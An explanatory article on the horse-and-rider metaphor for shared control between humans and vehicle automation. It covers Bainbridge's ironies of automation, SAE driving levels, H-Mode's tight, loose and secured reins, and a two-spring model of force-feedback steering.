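# The horse-and-rider metaphor for shared control between humans and automation

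## Why automation leaves its operators unprepared

The horse-and-rider metaphor, or H-metaphor, is a proposal that a person and an automated vehicle should share control roughly as a rider and a well-trained horse do. Researchers at NASA's Langley Research Center and the University of Munich put it forward in 2003. It belongs to human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and engineers have since used it to design experimental controls for aircraft and cars. The researchers were responding to a problem in airliner cockpits, where computers had taken over most of the flying and pilots were sometimes poorly prepared to step in when the computers couldn't handle a situation.

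### Three ways to fly an airliner

Controlling a vehicle by hand is a loop. The operator observes the surroundings, compares them with what he or she wants, moves the stick or wheel to close the gap, and then watches and feels the result. An operator who keeps doing this is "in the loop", while one who has handed the task to a machine and no longer follows it closely is "out of the loop". *The H-Metaphor as a Guideline for Vehicle Automation and Interaction* (Flemisch, Adams and colleagues, 2003) gives trying to read a map while driving in heavy traffic as an example of how little the loop can be interrupted.

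Operators get some of the information in the control loop through their hands. This haptic feedback, or feedback by touch, includes both pressure on the skin and the sense of how one's own limbs are moving. In older aircraft, the linkage between the stick and the control surfaces worked in both directions, so a pilot could feel something of what the surfaces were doing. Late twentieth-century airliners no longer had that linkage. On some of them, such as Airbus models, the stick was a simple spring-loaded device, so the pilot felt the spring but not what the aircraft or the other pilot was doing.

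By then a crew had three main ways to fly. They could fly by hand, set a heading, altitude or speed on a panel for the autopilot and autothrottle to hold, or type a route into the flight management system, a computer that could fly the whole trip apart from the take-off. Goodrich, Flemisch and colleagues point out in *Application of the H-Mode, a Design and Interaction Concept* that engineers had designed the interfaces for these as three independent systems, and that a crew might be using all of them at once, with the aircraft's direction under one, its height under another and its speed under the third. Each also had sub-modes, some of which differed in important ways, such as whether the computer would protect the aircraft from stalling. This arrangement came from what the aviation researcher Earl Wiener called "one-box-at-a-time" automation, in which the manufacturer added a box whenever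 someone wanted a new function.

The flight management system flew the aircraft for long stretches, leaving the crew with almost nothing to do. When the plan changed, usually near an airport where they were already busy, they had to look up and type in codes to express a simple intention ("go over there"). A mistake could be fatal. The crew of American Airlines flight 965 entered a waypoint, a named point on the map, that was not on their intended route, and the aircraft crashed near Cali, Colombia.

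Automation also surprised pilots. One automatic system could take precedence over another, so the aircraft sometimes did things its pilots had not asked for, and "What is it doing now" became a well-known cockpit remark. Mode confusion, a mistaken belief about what the automation is currently doing or who is responsible for what, became a research subject of its own. Automation also made it harder to notice when pilots stopped doing their part. An aircraft flown by hand soon wanders if the pilot stops paying attention, but when a pilot supervising a computer does the same, there is no sign of it until something goes wrong. Goodrich and colleagues cite the loss of the Learjet carrying the golfer Payne Stewart as an extreme example of how an incapacitated crew can go unnoticed until it is far too late.

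Some caution is warranted because these accounts come from people promoting an alternative, but they draw on a large body of earlier cockpit research. Flemisch and colleagues acknowledge that commercial aviation maintained a fairly high level of safety, which they credit to intense, repeated training of professional pilots. They worried about what would happen when the same style of automation reached ordinary drivers, who lack that training.

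### Bainbridge's ironies

The general pattern was already familiar by then. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, had described it in the five-page paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983), writing mostly with industrial process plants in mind. By "irony" she meant circumstances that produce the opposite of what one would expect.

She starts with a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and tries to remove as much of the operator's work as possible. The designer automates whatever he or she can, which leaves the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks that were too hard to automate. In practice, the operator has to watch the automation and take over, or call someone who can, when it fails.

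Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. Bainbridge describes how an experienced operator moves a process from one level to another with few adjustments, so the output moves smoothly to its new value. A novice overshoots, corrects, and overshoots the other way. An expert who has spent months watching a screen may now perform like the novice, and may not be able to tell whether the wobble comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy corrections. The automation has also just failed, so the process is probably misbehaving and needs a better operator than usual.

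Knowledge also fades without use, and an operator who never runs the plant gets little chance to use what the training course covered. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on skills their operators had gained by running such plants by hand, experience that later operators would lack. Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Those who ran a plant manually might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to act within seconds of an alarm has not had that time to prepare.

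Researchers now call that missing feel situation awareness. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) uses the psychologist Mica Endsley's three-part definition: noticing what matters in the surroundings, understanding what it means, and anticipating what will happen next. A driver passing a row of parked cars notices that one has its front wheel turned, understands that it might pull out, and gets ready to brake. A driver who looks up from a phone at that moment has to go through all three steps in the time left.

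Telling operators to pay attention is not enough, because people can't do it for long. Bainbridge cites Norman Mackworth's vigilance studies, which showed that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual watch for more than about half an hour over something where very little happens. An alarm can replace the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve the problem either, since people can copy numbers without taking them in. A good automatic controller can also mask a developing problem by compensating for a slow drift until the drift is more than it can handle. The operator sees a steady reading until the process goes out of control.

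A company installs a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account. The person monitoring it therefore can't check its decisions as it makes them, and can only judge whether the outcome looks acceptable. If human judgement wasn't good enough for the task in the first place, it is hard to see why it should be trusted here. Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task". The job is also miserable, because it is dull but carries heavy responsibility. She knew of a plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual.

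Bainbridge based her argument on a modest number of studies and a lot of familiarity with control rooms. In 2017, Barry Strauch published a tribute with the same main title, *Ironies of Automation*, and concluded that the issues she raised were still unresolved. Strauch had retired from the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, and he drew on decades of them. He also cited a very direct test of her claim about watching, an experiment by Christopher Wickens and Colin Kessel. In it, people caught system failures better when they controlled the system by hand than when they monitored an automatic controller.

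The evidence that skills fade with automation is weaker than commonly believed. de Winter and colleagues reviewed it and found little that isolates automation as the cause. In a 1958 laboratory study, people learned to hold a model plane level and on target, then returned one or two years later. They performed worse for roughly the first fifteen minutes, then recovered. This suggests the skill is not lost for good, but that recovery is far too slow if the takeover has to happen in ten seconds. A 2016 simulator study of pilots found that short-haul crews flew better by hand than long-haul crews, who make fewer landings a year, but the two groups flew different types of aircraft. A proper trial would need one group of operators to give up automation for a long period while another kept it, and volunteers for that are hard to find.

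Automation can sometimes increase awareness. In some driving experiments, people with a reason to stay attentive knew more about the traffic around them when the car steered, presumably because they had attention to spare. Operators still tend strongly to fall out of the loop, but the setting and their incentives affect whether they do.

Bainbridge argued that a system should shut itself down if doing so is simple and cheap, which works for some plants but not for an aircraft in flight. If a failure unfolds within seconds, only an automatic response will be fast enough, and if nobody can make that response reliable and the consequences are unacceptable, nobody should build the system. For the cases in between, she recommended that operators take manual control for a short time in every shift or, failing that, practise on a simulator, although a simulator cannot reproduce a fault that nobody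 has thought of. Her last irony was that the most reliable systems, where operators almost never have to step in, may need the most spending on training.

She also described the difficulty as a paradox. Automation gives the operator a task that only someone already in control of the process could do. One way out is to never remove the operator from control.

### Sharing and trading

The terms for that option come from a report on remotely operated undersea machines, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. In it, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) distinguished sharing control, where the human and computer work on the same task at the same time, from trading control, where they work on it at different times.

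Adaptive cruise control is an everyday example of trading control. The car maintains its speed and its distance from the vehicle in front until the driver takes over. The nearest everyday example of sharing control is lane-keeping assistance that applies a gentle turning force to the steering wheel while the driver steers. This is called haptic shared control, because the driver can feel through the wheel which way the system is steering and can give way or resist. A driver can share the steering and trade control of the speed on the same trip.

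People, including experts, use "shared control" loosely for any setup in which the automation is imperfect and the human matters. De Winter and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which the human and the automation act together on a task that either could do alone under the right conditions. A collision warning doesn't qualify because the human still does all the acting. The computer that keeps an unstable military jet in the air doesn't qualify either, because no pilot could do that part unaided.

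In airliner cockpits, pilots and automation mostly traded control rather than sharing it. Flemisch, Kelsch and colleagues (2008), in *Automation spectrum, inner / outer compatibility*, call the usual design an "either/or" relationship. The human switches the automation on and is often out of the loop for that task. The horse metaphor was an attempt to design for shared control instead.

### The levels of driving automation

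Cars now have their own standard vocabulary for automation, first issued in 2014 by SAE International, an engineering standards body. The current version, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), defines six levels.

| Level | The system's part | The person's part |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no automation | At most, warnings or a momentary emergency action | Drives |
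| 1: driver assistance | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and supervises |
| 2: partial | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road, supervises, steps in when necessary |
| 3: conditional | Does all the driving, under set conditions | Need not supervise, but must take over on request |
| 4: high | Does all the driving under set conditions, and reaches a safe state unaided | Rides as a passenger |
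| 5: full | Does all the driving wherever a typical driver could | Rides as a passenger |

A level of driving automation applies to whichever feature is switched on, so one car can operate at several levels in a single trip. The level also describes the role a person is supposed to play. Someone who ignores the road while using cruise control is still the driver, but is neglecting that role. The levels therefore don't show what people actually do behind the wheel. They also assign each part of the driving task to either the person or the automation, which makes them an awkward fit when both steer together.

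A Level 2 car may steer, brake and accelerate for an hour without help, but the driver is still responsible for supervising it throughout. According to SAE International, this is because a Level 2 system cannot recognise or respond to some events. The car can't warn the driver about an event it hasn't recognised, so the driver has to notice it unprompted and act at once. This is the monitoring job Bainbridge described, now done on the motorway by people with no special training for it.

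At Level 3, the person no longer has to supervise the driving. They become a "fallback-ready user", who may look away from the road but has to remain receptive to a takeover request, the signal that the human must resume control. The system has to give that signal early enough for the user to respond appropriately. The user should also react to obvious mechanical trouble, such as a broken suspension part, even if no request comes. A Level 4 car will deal with a failure by bringing itself to a safe state, even if the person inside is asleep. A Level 3 car may be able to do so in some circumstances, but the standard doesn't require it to, so the human has to be ready to take over. Level 3 is therefore a form of traded control in which the human is allowed to be out of the loop but must resume control on demand.

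Carmakers have had mixed success selling Level 3 systems. Mercedes-Benz won German approval for its system, Drive Pilot, at the end of 2021. Drivers could watch a film while it was running, but according to *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, it worked only in congested motorway traffic at up to 64 km/h, in daylight and good weather, on roads with detailed digital maps. German buyers paid 5,000 to 9,000 euros for it. BMW has left its Level 3 system off the facelifted 7 Series, citing weak demand, though Padeanu (2026), in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*, reports that development continues. Volkswagen, by contrast, has a permit to test Level 3 in the Chinese city of Hefei and is aiming for deliveries in 2027, as Lambert (2026) reports in *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*.

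Mercedes dropped Drive Pilot from the new S-Class in January 2026. Its successor is a more capable Level 2 system that can handle lane changes, junctions and traffic lights throughout a trip, while the driver keeps both hands on the wheel and watches.

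## What the horse-and-rider metaphor says

Flemisch and colleagues introduced the horse through a story. A cyclist who is late for an appointment is riding through a wooded park and needs a map to find the way. Even a skilled cyclist can't read a map while steering around trees, crowds and other cyclists, so this one has to keep stopping. The cyclist then sees a policeman on a horse, though only the policeman is visible above the crowd until he reaches a clearing. He moves quickly and easily past the same obstacles while often turning his attention to other things and to the people around him.

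A bicycle needs constant steering, but a horse will avoid a tree even while its rider looks at a map. The rider can still feel through the saddle and the reins what the horse is doing, and can shorten the reins and choose the path. Airliner automation had freed pilots' hands without letting them feel what the aircraft was doing, and the researchers wanted a vehicle that offered both.

### How a design metaphor works

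The horse-and-rider metaphor follows the example of the desktop metaphor, which Xerox devised for handling documents on a computer and Apple and others refined. Someone who had worked at a real desk could guess how to use the electronic one.

To explain why this helps, Flemisch and colleagues borrowed an idea from Donald Norman, a psychologist who writes about design. The designer of a machine has a picture of how it works, and the user forms another by using it. Because the two never meet, the designer can communicate only through the machine, its labels and its manuals, which Norman called the "system image". If that image is muddled, the user ends up with the wrong picture. A pilot who has to ask what the aircraft is doing now has this problem. A good metaphor gives users a rough picture to start from, which they can then correct with experience. It also gives the engineers and trainers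 on a project a common goal.

A metaphor carries over only some features of its source. The computer desktop, for example, works as a metaphor without having legs. Flemisch and colleagues called this latitude "plasticity": designers can and must adapt the metaphor, but if they change it too much, it no longer helps people guess what the machine will do. The researchers left much open, including whether a tight rein, with the human deciding the immediate movement, and a loose rein, with the automation deciding it, should be two separate modes or the ends of a scale. They also doubted that any list of features could convey the difference from ordinary automation, and suggested that readers ride a motorcycle, drive a car with cruise control and then ride a horse.

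### What the horse contributes

A horse avoids obstacles without instruction. It can see almost all around itself, but not the ground directly in front of its feet, so at a run it relies partly on what it saw several strides earlier. It avoids obstacles without much general intelligence, and Flemisch and colleagues concluded that engineers should concentrate on a limited range of situations that matter for immediate safety and not attempt human-like reasoning. In their 2006 paper on aircraft, Goodrich and colleagues gave an example of what this leaves to the human. Automation at that time could detect an object in the way but was far from being able to tell in general whether the object was an empty bag or a chunk of concrete.

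A rider can also feel what the horse is about to do, and so can the driver of a cart, whose only physical link to the horse is the reins. If the horse wants to go round a rut, it turns its head, and the driver feels the tension in the reins change. The driver can then relax the reins to accept the new direction or tighten them to refuse it. A pull has a direction as well as a strength, so it can express "over there" without typed codes.

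When a horse is unsure where to go, it may slow down and look for a clear path while trying to get the rider's attention back. The equivalent vehicle would start to move more cautiously and stably, and its driver would feel through the controls where it was trying to go. The horse shows its rider that something is wrong by slowing down, whereas the controllers Bainbridge described compensated smoothly for problems without revealing them.

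The horse also responds to how engaged its rider is. If the reins go completely slack, it can infer that the rider isn't paying much attention and adjust what it expects from them. A vehicle could get similar information from the force of a hand on the stick, but most airliner automation had no way to detect how engaged the pilot was.

Finally, a vehicle that receives no direction should stop or keep away from danger. This is its safe default, which is what the automation does when the human doesn't respond. An aircraft can't just stop, so Goodrich and colleagues wanted an aircraft to declare an emergency and divert to a suitable airport if its pilot was incapacitated.

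Flemisch and colleagues expected the vehicle to follow the user's wishes unless there was good cause to deviate. If there was, the user should be able to sense at once how serious the situation was and what the vehicle would do about it, which they called "transparency of will". In their comparison of vehicle types, an ordinary car has no will to negotiate with, while the automation of a late twentieth-century airliner had something like one, but it was hidden.

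### What the researchers ruled out

The proposal suggested starting with a force-feedback side stick, which is closer to driving a cart than to sitting on a horse. It did not call for a replica of a horse, because nobody designed horses for riding and some riding technique is more cryptic than a machine needs. For example, to move from a trot to a canter, a rider puts the outside leg back, keeps the inside leg just behind the girth and kicks with both, and there is no reason to make a driver learn that.

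They also ruled out a temperamental vehicle and one that would routinely operate without a human, although they allowed exceptions to the second rule for abnormal conditions such as an incapacitated operator. This rule separates the proposal from the driverless car, but the team saw a connection between the two. *At the crossroads of manually controlled and automated transport* (Flemisch, Goodrich and Conway, 2005) described design metaphors as a way to open new paths between manual and fully automated vehicles. A year later, Goodrich and colleagues suggested that the horse might be a necessary step towards autonomous vehicles, and in many cases an alternative to them.

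They did not claim to be the first to think of the horse. They mentioned Pegasus, the flying horse of Greek myth, and a 1990 paper that used the horse as inspiration for the internal structure of a mobile robot. They also did not think anyone would soon build something "so wonderful and intelligent as a horse". They expected simple systems to be feasible with the technology of the time, at least in well-structured settings, but warned that a vehicle below a minimum level of capability and reliability "could go lame or might buck".

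The most important concession was that riders need substantial training and, because horses are not perfect, vigilance even when the ride seems routine. Flemisch and colleagues expected people using any vehicle built on the metaphor to need the same, because technology will never be perfect either. They reminded readers that Pegasus threw his rider, Bellerophon, who had tried to go too high.

This is hard to reconcile with the park scene. The policeman appeals to us because he seems free to attend to other things, but Bainbridge said people can't stay vigilant over a machine that nearly always works. The metaphor's defenders can answer that staying aware through one's hands is easier than watching a screen. That may be true, but it needs testing, and the 2003 memorandum contained no experiments.

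### Training, bonds and herds

Much of the memorandum is about actual horses, including how to train them, and later researchers have taken up less of this material. A young horse usually isn't fit to ride, so a trainer has to "break" it, or start it under saddle, to make it so gentle and reliable that anyone can ride it. The trainer teaches it what each cue means and, in a step called "sacking", gradually exposes it to odd things, such as a sack, until it learns to ignore what doesn't matter. Each new task should be no more than one step from something the horse already knows. Pressure from the leg or hand works well as a cue because the trainer can release it as soon as the horse responds, whereas punishment mostly teaches the horse to be afraid.

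Flemisch and colleagues used the way horses are broken in as a guide to developing and testing a vehicle in stages. They didn't expect customers to break in their own cars, at least at first.

The relationship between horse and rider also changes over time. Mary Wanless, whose riding manual the researchers quote at length, describes a "spiral of increasing tension", in which a horse that gets inconsistent signals becomes more and more rigid and may end up ignoring its rider. Precise, consistent signals help both of them relax. Horses also rank the people who handle them in their hierarchy of leaders and followers, and a rider who seems inexperienced or hesitant may end up below the horse. This ranking affects whose lead the horse follows, particularly when there is danger. The researchers didn't recommend that vehicles rank their drivers in this way.

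Flemisch and colleagues were also interested in bonding. With an ordinary vehicle, only the human adapts. A horse adapts too, and can form a bond with one person that lasts for years. A vehicle might likewise learn what to expect from its usual operator. They left this for later and advised early builders to concentrate on the immediate physical interaction. That seems wise, because adaptation conflicts with two of their other goals. They wanted vehicles to behave predictably, since nobody can safely look away from one that doesn't, and they wanted a standard "language" of forces and signals across cars and aircraft, since the same person might use both in succession. A car that has spent five years adjusting to its owner could confuse someone who borrows it.

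Horses feel safer in herds and tend to follow one another, so trainers have an older horse lead a young one. Vehicles that could follow in the same way might keep their spacing on the approach to a busy airport, or drive close together in a line on a motorway, which engineers call platooning. This would simplify the travellers' job, since each vehicle would handle its own merging and spacing. The risk is that many machines reacting to each other can produce behaviour that nobody planned. "We do not want a destructive stampede," the researchers wrote, and they insisted that operators keep appropriate authority.

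### Only the near future

By 2006, Goodrich and colleagues had limited the metaphor to a vehicle's near-term actions, observing that horses don't worry about what is hours ahead. The horse-like part would look ahead only as far as needed for the current action, the likely next ones and any nearby hazards. A separate system would work alongside it to plan the whole trip and monitor progress.

They admitted that stopping the crew from programming a whole flight might seem backwards when a computer can store one. Their first reason was to keep the pilot occupied. A pilot who can't set up everything in advance has to handle the controls from time to time throughout the flight, and this "regular, but relaxed, physical involvement" should help the pilot stay aware of the situation. They deliberately gave up some of the labour savings of automation because too little work was part of the problem.

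Their second reason was about communication. Near-term actions may be urgent, and a misunderstanding about them can be dangerous. If the human and the automation deal only with what is happening now, they need few signals, and only a few responses make sense in any situation. There is less to misread than with a flight management system, and no need for a long exchange.

Even with the restriction, somebody has to give the planning system a long-range route, and could give it the wrong one. But the crew has another chance to notice the mistake, because they stay physically involved while the aircraft flies the route.

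### How the idea spread

De Winter and colleagues credit Norman, whose work the 2003 team had quoted, with making the horse metaphor more popular through *The Design of Future Things* (2007). The book offered general readers a theory of how people and smart machines should interact. In a talk with the same title for a driving conference, also in 2007, Norman called partial automation "confusing, frustrating and dangerous". He wanted technology that augments people's abilities and uses sights, sounds and touch to keep human and machine continually aware of each other.

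Learnlets' *Norman's Design of Future Things* (2013), a blog post about Norman's book, recounts his distinction between loose-rein and close-rein control, then adds that the rider can sometimes be asleep. The blogger recalls a man in an Irish pub who missed the days when "the horse knew the way home". This retelling changes the metaphor, because a horse that carries a sleeping man home is working without an operator, which Flemisch and colleagues had excluded from routine use.

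The metaphor doesn't seem to have had much influence outside research. Strömberg, Pettersson and Ju (2018), in *Horse, Butler or Elevator?*, judged that neither the horse metaphor nor its alternatives had caught on. Other researchers had by then compared the driver and the car to a husband and wife, or to players on the same team.

### Butlers, elevators and guide dogs

Strömberg and colleagues also tried out several of these metaphors in three workshops in 2016 and 2017. They asked 27 people with some experience of automated vehicles to design the interaction between a person and a car. The participants worked in eight groups, using cards that each described a possible relationship. They then acted out their designs in a mock-up made of four chairs and the outline of a car drawn on paper.

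One group compared three of the cards by how much human involvement each implied. A butler needs little because he takes an order and handles the details, while a horse needs a lot of involvement. Relay racers switch between doing everything and doing nothing, which is another form of traded control. The group chose the horse and designed a car that mostly acted on its own but was easy to control with a small movement. If the car found a better route, it would change the way it drove as a hint.

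The elevator group designed for a different user, an elderly person riding to hospital. Their car offered a few simple choices and announced things with sounds. That makes sense for someone who doesn't want to drive, but it gives the passenger little to do between choosing a destination and getting there. One participant found the elevator "so machine like" and preferred the guide dog, which another group had used as the model for a car that pushed back through the pedal.

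The metaphor affected which senses the designers used. Groups that started from a relationship between two people, such as master and butler, tended to rely on speech alone, while those that started from an animal or an object made more use of touch. The researchers also found that familiar metaphors involving movement, including the horse, the elevator and the guide dog, were easier to turn into a design than vague ones. For example, a group that chose a "shapeshifter" designed a car that could do almost anything and had trouble describing it.

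This offers some support for the 2003 team's belief that a horse would lead designers towards touch, but the evidence is slim because these were one-day exercises with few designers and no driving. The imagined car was also a Level 4 vehicle, which can reach a safe state without help, so a butler or an elevator is a reasonable model for it. But if the human may have to correct the automation at any moment, a model in which they mostly give orders or pick a destination leaves out this essential task. Several groups also found that their metaphor began to get in the way after a while, with one participant saying, "Maybe it's not the elevator but more of a plane."

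### The trouble with riding

In a published debate with his colleague De Winter, Abbink, who favours haptic shared control, argued that the horse is an apt metaphor for it because rider and horse learn each other's limits and habits through touch. De Winter objected that horses are hard to ride and that they hurt people. He said that Abbink, instead of taking the human out of the loop, wanted "to bring an animal into the loop". He cited injury statistics suggesting that riding may have the highest likelihood of injury and death of any recreational activity, and quoted Norman's own remark that smooth interaction between horse and rider "requires considerable skill". He also complained that the metaphor came with no suggestions for putting it into practice.

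The complaint about practice is too harsh. The 2003 memorandum described only general characteristics because Flemisch and colleagues were wary of narrowing the options too early, but by 2006 Goodrich and colleagues had described a control system in some detail. The injury figures don't weaken the metaphor much either, because it doesn't have to include a horse's worst features. Horses hurt people partly because they are large animals that take fright, and Flemisch and colleagues had excluded a temperamental vehicle from the start.

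The point about skill is harder to answer. Flemisch and colleagues had already conceded that riding takes substantial training, but they had a partial reply. They noted that most people who drive a horse and cart for a living get by with informal instruction and some trial and error, and using their proposed side stick was closer to driving a cart than to riding. Goodrich and colleagues also reported that a small group of prospective users accepted the idea in interviews and intuitively understood what such a vehicle would do.

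The 2003 team chose the horse partly because people in almost any culture could understand it as a means of transport. Most drivers today have seen horses and know roughly what reins are for, but far fewer have felt a horse hesitate or know how much pull on the reins is too much. The design tries to use this physical knowledge. Strömberg and colleagues noticed that their participants struggled with metaphors they didn't fully understand. A driver who has never ridden may recognise the idea and still have to learn how the controls feel.

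## How tight rein and loose rein divide control

H-Mode is the working interface that NASA and the German Aerospace Center (DLR) developed from the horse metaphor. The human and the automation both act on one force-feedback control, a stick, lever or steering wheel that a motor can also move. Whether the rein is tight or loose determines who decides the immediate movement, what the other party still does, and what each can feel.

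| Rein | Who decides the immediate movement | What the other party does | What each can feel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tight | The human | The automation assists and watches for hazards | The human feels any guidance or warning in the control, and the automation senses the human's force on it |
| Loose | The automation, within a task the human has set | The human stays in contact, adjusts the task and can take over | The human feels the automation's commands as it gives them, and the automation senses nudges and grip |
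| Secured | The automation | The human is temporarily out of the loop | Nothing passes through the hands, so the human relies on sights and sounds |

Goodrich and colleagues say that whichever party decides the immediate movement has the "locus of control". Even on a tight rein, a pilot doesn't fly entirely by hand, because a computer always keeps the aircraft stable and turns stick movements into changes of flight path. Goodrich and colleagues compare this layer to the parts of a horse's nervous system that run its muscles. The tightness of the rein determines who directs this layer.

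On a loose rein, the aircraft might follow a published route while keeping its distance from other traffic, or make a quick, precise maneuver such as raising the nose just before touchdown. A pilot with a light hand on the stick can feel each command, and small signals mark events such as the start of a descent. The pilot can also adjust the task by pressing on the controls. Pressure on the speed lever changes the gap to the aircraft in front, and a light force on the stick moves the intended landing point. The stick feels heavier as the pilot approaches the limit of what the automation allows.

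Secured rein came later, in car prototypes such as the one Baltzer, Altendorf and colleagues describe in *Mediating the Interaction between Human and Automation during the Arbitration Processes*. The name comes from a rider who lays the reins down or fastens them to the saddle. The driver lets go of the control, and the automation steers and chooses the manoeuvres, including when to overtake. The driver can still change the target speed on a touchscreen. The designers intended this mode only for specially certified stretches of road with no unexpected roadworks.

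This departs from the original idea, in which the human always stayed physically in touch. The driver's role is also unclear. Baltzer and colleagues compare the driver to a rider who can "focus on something else". Yet Flemisch, Canpolat and colleagues (2017), who include Baltzer, write in *Shared and cooperative control of ground and air vehicles* that a driver on a secured rein has to observe the traffic. The car may steer identically under both descriptions, but only the first would let the driver read a book.

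### How the reins relate to the SAE levels

The three reins and the SAE levels share some history. According to *Biologically Inspired Automotive User Interfaces for Partially and Highly Automated Maneuver Gestures* (Herzberger, Usai and colleagues, 2022), a group led by BASt, Germany's federal highway research institute, translated the reins into assisted, partially automated and highly automated driving in 2012, and SAE later extended that scheme. Flemisch belonged to both the BASt-led group and the team behind the paper, so this is partly an inventor's account of his own influence.

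Tight rein roughly corresponds to Level 1, loose rein to Level 2, and secured rein to Level 3 or 4, but the actual level can be lower. If the automation on a tight rein acts only when a collision is imminent, the vehicle is at Level 0, because the standard doesn't count a momentary emergency action as driving automation. Secured rein is at Level 2 if the driver has to watch the traffic.

The SAE levels also leave out most of what the rein metaphor describes. Herzberger and colleagues point out that the levels don't specify how a driver starts a long sequence of automated driving and keeps some control over it. For a simulator study, *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) built two versions of a car that kept its own speed and helped with the steering. Both were meant to represent Level 2, but they divided the steering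 differently. In one, the driver and the automation shared it, turning the wheel together all the time. In the other, they traded it. The automation let go as soon as the driver's turning force, or torque, passed 0.2 newton metres, which is about the pull of a 100-gram weight hanging from the rim of a wheel 38 centimetres across. Once the driver's torque had stayed below that threshold for a second, the automation gradually took hold again.

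### The stick that pushes back

A force-feedback control is easiest to build in a vehicle that already links its controls to the wheels or flaps electronically, because engineers can program how the stick feels without being constrained by a mechanical connection. Flemisch, Kelsch and colleagues (2008), in *Cooperative Control and Active Interfaces for Vehicle Assistance and Automation*, argue that force is a practical signal because it reaches the driver through the control that needs moving. The driver can answer the same way, for example by pushing the wheel past a certain resistance to show that they mean to leave the lane.

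*Who's the Boss?* (Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2020) describes a simple version in a driving simulator. A motor turns the steering wheel through a belt, and a sensor reads the wheel's angle. The automation calculates the angle it would choose, and a controller sets the motor's torque based on the difference between that angle and the actual one. The driver can push back, and the automation takes the resulting angle into account when it next plans a path, 0.3 seconds later.

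This only works if a person can turn the wheel against the motor. *Modulation of Control Authority in Adaptive Haptic Shared Control Paradigms* (Izadi and Ghasemi, 2020) therefore recommends a light motor with low gearing and a controller that pushes with moderate strength. If the motor held the wheel at its target angle with unlimited force, the driver would feel what the automation was doing but couldn't override it.

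### Two springs on one wheel

The simplest way to understand this arrangement is to imagine two springs attached to the steering wheel. One pulls it towards the angle the human wants, and the other pulls it towards the angle the automation is aiming for. Each spring pulls harder the further the wheel is from its preferred angle. The wheel comes to rest where the two pulls cancel out:

Kh·(θh − θ) = Ka·(θ − θa)

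Solving for θ gives the angle at which the wheel settles:

θ = (Kh·θh + Ka·θa) / (Kh + Ka)

Here θ is the actual angle of the wheel, θh is the angle the human wants, and θa is the angle the automation is aiming for. Kh is the stiffness of the human's hold on the wheel, which is the extra torque the human applies for each degree the wheel is from θh. Ka is the automation's stiffness, measured the same way from θa. θ is a weighted average of θh and θa, with the stiffer party's angle counting for more.

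Suppose the human steers toward 10 degrees while the automation steers toward 0, or straight ahead. The human's stiffness is 2. If the automation's stiffness is 0.5, the wheel settles at (2 × 10 + 0.5 × 0) / 2.5, or 8 degrees, which is close to the human's target, as on a tight rein. If the automation's stiffness is 8, the wheel settles at 20 / 10, or 2 degrees, which is close to the automation's target.

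The two cases also feel different. At 8 degrees, the wheel is 2 degrees short of the human's target, and the human pushes with 4 units of torque, which the automation matches in the opposite direction. At 2 degrees, the wheel is 8 degrees short and the human pushes with 16. A driver can therefore feel that the automation is steering toward a different angle, and roughly how strongly. If the human and the automation have the same target, both springs relax and the wheel goes to that angle, whatever the stiffnesses are.

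The human can change Kh at any moment. Bhardwaj and colleagues explain that drivers stiffen their hold by gripping harder and tensing opposing arm muscles, and soften it by relaxing with their hands still on the wheel. In the example with the stiff automation, a driver who raises Kh from 2 to 8 moves the wheel from 2 degrees to 5, and raising it to 32 brings the wheel to 8 degrees. This shifts authority from the automation to the driver without anyone pressing a button, and authority shifts back when the driver relaxes.

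A driver can also get the same result by aiming further. With a stiffness of 2 against the automation's 8, a driver who wants the wheel at 10 degrees can steer as if aiming for 50. But this takes 80 units of torque, and the wheel will swing well past 10 degrees if the automation suddenly disengages.

The model leaves out a lot, starting with time. Izadi and Ghasemi use a fuller equation for the torque τh that the driver applies to the wheel:

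τh = Kh·(θh − θ) + Bh·(ωh − ω) − Jh·α

The first term is the spring. In the second, Bh is damping, a resistance that depends on speed, while ωh and ω are the rates at which the intended angle and the wheel's angle change. In the last, Jh is the inertia of the driver's arms and α is the wheel's angular acceleration. The full model also includes the inertia of the wheel, shaft and motor, the gearing between them, and the torque the road sends back through the steering. Once the wheel is still and the intentions are steady, the damping and inertia terms vanish. If one also ignores the road and the gearing, the model reduces to the two-spring formula, which gives the angle where the wheel settles but not how long it takes to get there or whether it overshoots.

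Real controllers may not behave like springs either. The one in Bhardwaj and colleagues' simulator also added up the gap between the wheel's angle and its target angle over time, so it pushed harder the longer the driver held the wheel away from the target. If the driver's grip stayed constant, such a controller would slowly pull the wheel toward its target. Drivers' intentions also change. A driver who feels the wheel resist may look up, notice a cyclist and decide not to turn, and prompting such changes is much of the reason for having the resistance.

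The formula also produces an average when averaging is a bad idea. If the human steers left around an obstacle and the automation steers right, the average sends the vehicle straight into it.

### The car that did 80 per cent of the steering

An early lane-keeping system divided the effort differently. Flemisch and colleagues reported in 2008 that it supplied about 80 per cent of the force needed to keep the car on the road. The driver had to supply the other 20 per cent and so stayed involved in steering. If holding the wheel through a bend takes 5 newton metres, the motor provides 4 and the driver 1. A driver who stops steering will soon notice the car drifting out of the bend.

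Doing 80 per cent of the steering work is different from having 80 per cent of the stiffness in the two-spring model. In the two-spring example, the driver and the automation aim for different angles, and their stiffnesses determine which angle prevails. The lane-keeping system and its driver aim for the same angle and split the work of holding it against the car's tendency to straighten up. That tendency comes from the road, which the two-spring model ignores. A system could do 80 per cent of the work and still give way easily to a driver who wanted to go somewhere else.

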